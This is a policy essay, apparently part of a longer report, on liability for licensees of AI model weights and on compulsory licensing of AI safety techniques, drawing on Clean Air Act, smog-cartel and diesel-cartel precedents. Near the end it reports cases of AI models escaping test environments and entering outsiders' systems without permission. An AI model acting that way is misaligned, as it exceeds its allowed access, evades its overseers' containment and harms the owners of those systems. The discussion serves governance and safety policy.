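A licensee could not defend itself simply by showing that other companies also run models without filters. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not equipping the boat with a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. They think voluntary safety standards may already carry some legal weight for the same reason. Licence conditions could also carry weight, by giving courts a written account of what a careful licensee does.

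When licensees run identical copies of a model, victims may be unable to show whose copy harmed them. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in a 1980 case about a harmful drug that many companies had made. It allowed a victim to claim from the manufacturers according to their market shares. Applied to AI, that rule would make careful licensees pay for harm caused by careless ones, so it would be better to require logs that identify whose copy was responsible.

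In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required AI developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state could have sought damages if they did not. The bill also covered copies of a model that others had altered using limited computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to large developers as companies, for example those that spend heavily on research. Such a law would miss a small licensee that holds a frontier model, unless the licence imposed the same duties.

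The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in early 2025. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. The original manufacturer remains liable for defects present from the start, and for missing security updates while it controls the software. A developer that handed over its weights would therefore usually escape liability for a licensee's changes, though victims could argue that easily removed safeguards were a defect from the start. A developer that hosts the model would find it much harder to avoid liability.

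Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. It would not cover most of a hospital's or company's losses from a cyberattack, and compensation for those would still depend on national law.

The EU's AI Act regulates developers but does not compensate victims, and it leaves a gap for modified models. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards can take minutes, so a licensee could generally do it without taking on those duties. A licence on weights would therefore need its own rule making the licensee responsible for the consequences of any change to the safeguards, however small.

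## Compulsory licensing of safety techniques

A government could order developers to share only their safety techniques, such as a filter for dangerous requests or a test for deception. Developers would keep their model weights, so there would be no extra copies to steal, and licensees could not undercut developers by selling the same models for less.

The main drawback is that developers may invent fewer safety techniques if they have to share them. Nobody has tried compulsory licensing of AI safety techniques. The closest precedents are pollution controls for cars, where, as with AI safety, most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer.

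### The reason to invent

Suppose a technique costs $25 million to develop and is worth $30 million to its inventor. Having a safer product accounts for $10 million of that, for example through fewer accidents. The other $20 million comes from being the only developer with the technique, because cautious customers then prefer its model. The figures are invented, but they show what a licence has to achieve:

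| Arrangement | Worth to the inventor | After the $25m cost | Does the inventor develop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | $30m | $5m gain | Yes |
| Shared free | $10m | $15m loss | No |
| Five licensees pay $2m each | $20m | $5m loss | No |
| Five licensees pay $3m each | $25m | Breaks even | Just |
| Five licensees pay $4m each | $30m | $5m gain | Yes |

With five licensees, the inventor goes ahead if:

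$10m + 5 × royalty ≥ $25m

The royalty must therefore be at least $3 million with five licensees, or $5 million with only three. It must also cover the risk of failure, so if the research has a 90 per cent chance of working, the minimum with five licensees rises to about $3.6 million.

At $3 million, the inventor would still earn more by keeping the technique secret, and that incentive disappears only at $4 million. The difference matters for techniques such as monitoring systems, which run on the developer's own computers, where competitors cannot see them.

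Mandatory free sharing does not deter developers from making cheap techniques. If this one cost $8 million, the developer would still make it despite having to give it away. Licensing fees can also fund research that would lose money under exclusive use. If the technique cost $35 million, the developer would lose money by keeping it exclusive, but would break even by using it and also licensing it to five companies for $5 million each.

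If each licensee also gains $10 million from a safer product, both sides would benefit from any royalty between $4 million and $10 million, so they should agree on a licence without government help. A compulsory licence makes a difference only when something prevents that deal. For example, a buyer cannot judge a secret technique before seeing it, and has less reason to pay after seeing it. The inventor might also gain more from being the only company with the technique than all the licensees together could pay. A compulsory licence could spread such a technique, but those that are most expensive to develop might no longer be worth inventing.

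### The Clean Air Act's licensing clause

The United States has had a compulsory licence for pollution controls since 1970. It applies to companies that must meet federal limits on emissions from new industrial plants, on hazardous pollutants or on emissions from new vehicles. Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory licensing*, the EPA, which also oversees the sharing of pesticide data, can ask the attorney general to take a patent owner to court. The attorney general must first find that:

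- the company needs the patented invention to meet the limit and cannot reasonably get access to it
- there is no reasonable alternative way to meet the limit
- the lack of access may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly.

A federal court can then order the owner to license the patent on reasonable terms.

The EPA set out its procedure in *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (eCFR, 1994), 24 years after the clause. Any company that has to meet one of the limits may petition the agency. *Findings prior to application to Attorney General* (Code of Federal Regulations) allows only one patent per application and requires the company to show that it first made reasonable efforts to get a licence.

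No court appears to have ever ordered a licence under this clause. The clause may have led patent owners to license voluntarily. Its conditions may also be too strict, since a company can often meet a pollution limit in more than one way. Either way, the clause provides no evidence on whether compulsory licences discourage people from inventing pollution controls.

If a government sets a strict safety standard and only one company knows how to meet it, the standard gives that company a monopoly. This is a good reason for compulsory licensing of safety techniques, which lets competitors comply.

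Copying the clause would achieve little for AI in the United States today. State laws on frontier models do not require a level of safety that a developer could reach only by using someone else's technique. The clause also covers only patents, and much of what makes an AI safety technique work is probably secret.

### The American smog agreement

In July 1955, American carmakers signed an agreement to license each other's patents on pollution-control devices without royalties and to exchange technical data. They also agreed not to publish their results or offer a device to the public unless they all consented, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

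The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969, alleging a 16-year conspiracy, according to the history website Pop History Dig. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* describes some of the charges. The companies allegedly agreed to install one device a year later than they could have. They also allegedly called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, then did so after outside companies developed similar equipment. And they allegedly used the agreement to limit what they paid for outsiders' patents.

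These charges fit the example of the $25 million technique. A carmaker that invented a better device had to share it with its main competitors for free, so it could not gain much of a lead. A limit on payments to outsiders would also have given them less reason to invent.

But no court decided whether the carmakers had delayed progress. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to the same court's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The companies then settled without admitting liability. States and cities brought their own lawsuits, claiming, for example, that the carmakers could have fitted a device for controlling engine fumes to their 1960 models, but waited until 1961 in California and 1963 in the rest of the country. In 1973 Judge Manuel Real dismissed more than 30 of these cases, ruling that competition law could restore competition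 but could not make companies clean the air.

Real also held that the exchange of licences was not illegal in itself. The carmakers' veto over each other's announcements could have slowed progress even if they had paid royalties. The case is therefore better evidence against letting competitors decide jointly when to use a technique than against free sharing. However, Real called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular" and gave some credence to the theory that industry works enthusiastically on such problems only when the government adds a profit motive.

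The October 1969 settlement stopped the carmakers from sharing confidential information on emission technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court later relaxed these terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which allows lawful joint research but still forbids agreements to delay installation. The carmakers also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer to share future patents or restrict publicity.

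The 1982 judgment also contains a compulsory licence. Anyone could use the American patents in the 1955 agreement free of charge if the patent application was filed before the settlement. The trade association had to give the EPA its technical reports from the last two years of the exchange. The free licence excluded later inventions, so it did not reduce the reward for inventing the next device. An AI licence could likewise give free access to old techniques and charge a royalty on new ones.

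### The German diesel case

A European case is firmer evidence of what can go wrong when competitors share safety work. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for restricting competition on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement. All the companies admitted their involvement.

Their cars injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that this removed their uncertainty about whether a competitor would clean its exhaust better than the law required.

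The Commission objected to only part of their cooperation. It accepted a standard opening for filling the tank, joint discussion of quality standards for AdBlue, and a shared software platform for controlling the dose.

A similar problem could arise with a shared AI filter. Each developer chooses how strict to make its filter, and a stricter filter annoys more of its ordinary customers. If licensees could agree on one setting, they would avoid losing customers to less strict competitors, but no company could use a stricter filter to attract cautious customers. A licence should therefore forbid such agreements and leave each company free to exceed the authority's minimum.

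### How developers share safety work now

AI developers already publish many of their safety techniques. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of which behaviour is better. In 2022 Anthropic published a method that trains a model to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. Some companies also release tools that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a model that checks requests and answers for harmful content.

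Developers also share safety information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, in 2023. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This may help a developer notice a problem, but not necessarily solve it. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that by mid-September the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

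The companies that signed the White House accord in September also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Those meetings could spread good techniques, but the accord does not appear to require any company to share its own. The government announced no way to enforce the accord, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Axios summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

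Competition law may discourage some sharing. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for an exemption so that developers could slow down together. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes similar opposition from the wider administration. Some senators were more sympathetic and had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit accuses the four companies of illegally coordinating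 a slowdown.

Nearly all of this dispute is about slowing development. Sharing a technique is easier to defend, since it helps competitors improve their products. OpenAI says the three companies need no exemption for their safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

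The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects competition experts' views on agreements to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One conceded that companies might avoid useful cooperation for fear of legal trouble. Another warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that reduce competition.

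An order to license a technique could reduce the legal risk, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement among themselves. But guidance would be simpler, because the Justice Department can already tell companies in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

### What developers keep to themselves

Compulsory licensing makes no difference for a safety technique that everyone can already use. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they keep secret. The most useful secrets are probably the details that make a published method work well, such as a filter's training examples, its settings and the record of attacks that got past it.

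Patents are unlikely to be the main obstacle to sharing safety techniques. OpenAI, for example, pledged in 2024 to use its patents only defensively. An effective licence would have to cover secret data and know-how, which would raise the problems of compensation and enforcement described earlier.

Partial publication also makes it harder to fund research through licence fees. Suppose a published paper gives each competitor $8 million of the $10 million benefit in the earlier example. Access to the remaining details is worth only $2 million to each competitor, less than the $3 million the inventor needs from each. The fees would not cover the cost of the research, even though the companies together gain far more than $25 million.

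Reports of failures may help other companies more than they hurt the company that writes them. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered outsiders' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in testing. A competitor can immediately use such a report to check its own test environments, and the company that writes it gives up little of commercial value.

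Safety problems sometimes have causes other than a lack of techniques. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. A licence would not have helped with that, because managers who are given a better way to test their models can still go ahead without waiting for the results.

### Techniques with other uses

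Some safety techniques also make a model more capable. The best-known example is training on people's judgments, which researchers developed partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. It later helped turn text-prediction models into popular chatbots. Sharing such a technique reduces the danger, but it also helps competitors catch up with the leading developer, so it could speed up the race between them.

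Licensees would probably ask for these techniques first, because they increase sales. An authority could test a model with and without a technique, and order a licence only if the technique made the model much safer but not much more capable. This test would work for a filter that blocks questions about weapons. It would be harder to apply to a method that improves both safety and capability, such as training an AI agent to follow instructions more reliably.

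Other techniques could help attackers. A filter's training data may reveal what the filter misses, and a collection of successful attacks shows people how to carry them out. If the inventor and five licensees each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent. Such a leak would usually do less lasting damage than a leak of weights, because developers can retrain the filter.

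Sharing also creates a weakness if every company uses the same filter, because one way around it may work on all their models. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing the method but training their own filters on different data, though they would lose some of the savings from sharing.

The owner of a filter could also run it as a service, checking requests that other developers send without giving them the filter itself. This keeps the filter secret but, as with a hosted model, lets the owner see what its competitors' customers are asking unless an independent custodian runs the service.

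### Cheaper safety and riskier models

The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues have studied what they call the safety-performance trade-off. A developer chooses both how capable to make its model and how much to spend on making it safe. If safety becomes cheaper, the developer may build a more capable and more dangerous model. This cancels some of the safety technique's benefit, and in some cases can raise the overall risk.

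A simple calculation, separate from Trager's model, shows when this could happen. Suppose that:

risk = k × capability²

developer's profit = revenue − L × risk

Here k is the danger at a given level of capability, and L is what the developer itself would lose in an accident. A licensed technique halves k. The developer then chooses the level of capability that maximises its profit:

| How revenue depends on capability | Change in capability | Change in risk |
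|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | Doubles | Doubles |
| Rises by the same amount with each doubling | Up 41% | None |
| Levels off towards a maximum | Up 26% | Down 21% |
| Any, but a rule keeps capability where it was | None | Halves |

In the first row, the technique makes every model safer than it would otherwise be, yet the public faces twice the risk. The developer gains because a more capable model earns more. Customers may gain too, so higher risk does not necessarily make everyone worse off. But the developer counts only its own losses, and a serious accident would also harm people who had no say in the decision.

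This effect is at least plausible for frontier AI, because better safeguards already influence what developers release, but its size is unknown. Anthropic's filters, for example, allowed it to sell Fable 5 to the public. The filters made each request safer but also let far more people use a model with dangerous abilities.

Developers may respond less if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, limits their progress. A licence could also help mainly the companies that are behind on safety. If those companies would have released equally capable models without the technique, using it would reduce their risk without encouraging them to take more.

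### Prizes and public funding

A government could pay for safety techniques and let everyone use them for free. In the example, it would have to add $15 million, the same amount as five royalties of $3 million, to the $10 million that the technique is worth to its inventor. Taxpayers rather than other developers would bear the cost, but small companies, universities and developers of open-weight models could use the technique without paying.

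The government could promise the money as a prize or provide it upfront as a grant. A grant of $16 million would be enough, but if the research has a 90 per cent chance of success, a prize would have to be about $17.8 million, because the developer receives nothing if the research fails. On average the two cost the government the same, but with a grant taxpayers bear the risk of failure. Officials awarding a grant must also pick a promising project before anyone knows whether it will work. A prize leaves that choice to researchers, but somebody must still judge whether the result makes models safer.

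Buying a technique after its invention would cost more than promising payment in advance. The inventor would already have spent the $25 million and would want at least $20 million to give up being the only company that has the technique. An advance promise has to cover only the shortfall in research costs.

Public money can also support work that has little commercial value. Suppose a technique mainly reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and is worth only $2 million to its inventor and to each of five licensees. Even if each licensee paid $2 million, the most it would willingly pay, the inventor would be $13 million short of its $25 million cost. A grant of $23 million would make the research worthwhile for the inventor even if it licensed the technique for free.

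Existing funds are fairly small. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million (about $20 million) international programme for alignment research, which is slightly less than the cost of the one technique in the example. Real costs vary widely, though, and academic work can be much cheaper than research at a frontier developer.

A government can make compulsory licensing a condition of funding. In 2007 Congress attached compulsory licensing of patents to federal subsidies for energy storage, including batteries for electric vehicles. KEI's *Compulsory licensing of patents under United States Energy Storage Competitiveness Act* gives the purpose as keeping the United States globally competitive. With a similar condition on AI safety grants, researchers would know before they started that they would have to share the results. Any claim for compensation would also be much weaker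 than if the government ordered the licence afterwards.

The largest developers might turn down such grants. Anthropic, for example, has large cash reserves and would be unlikely to give up control of a valuable technique for $15 million. Universities and small companies would be more likely to accept, but some of their research would require close access to a frontier model, which only its developer can provide.
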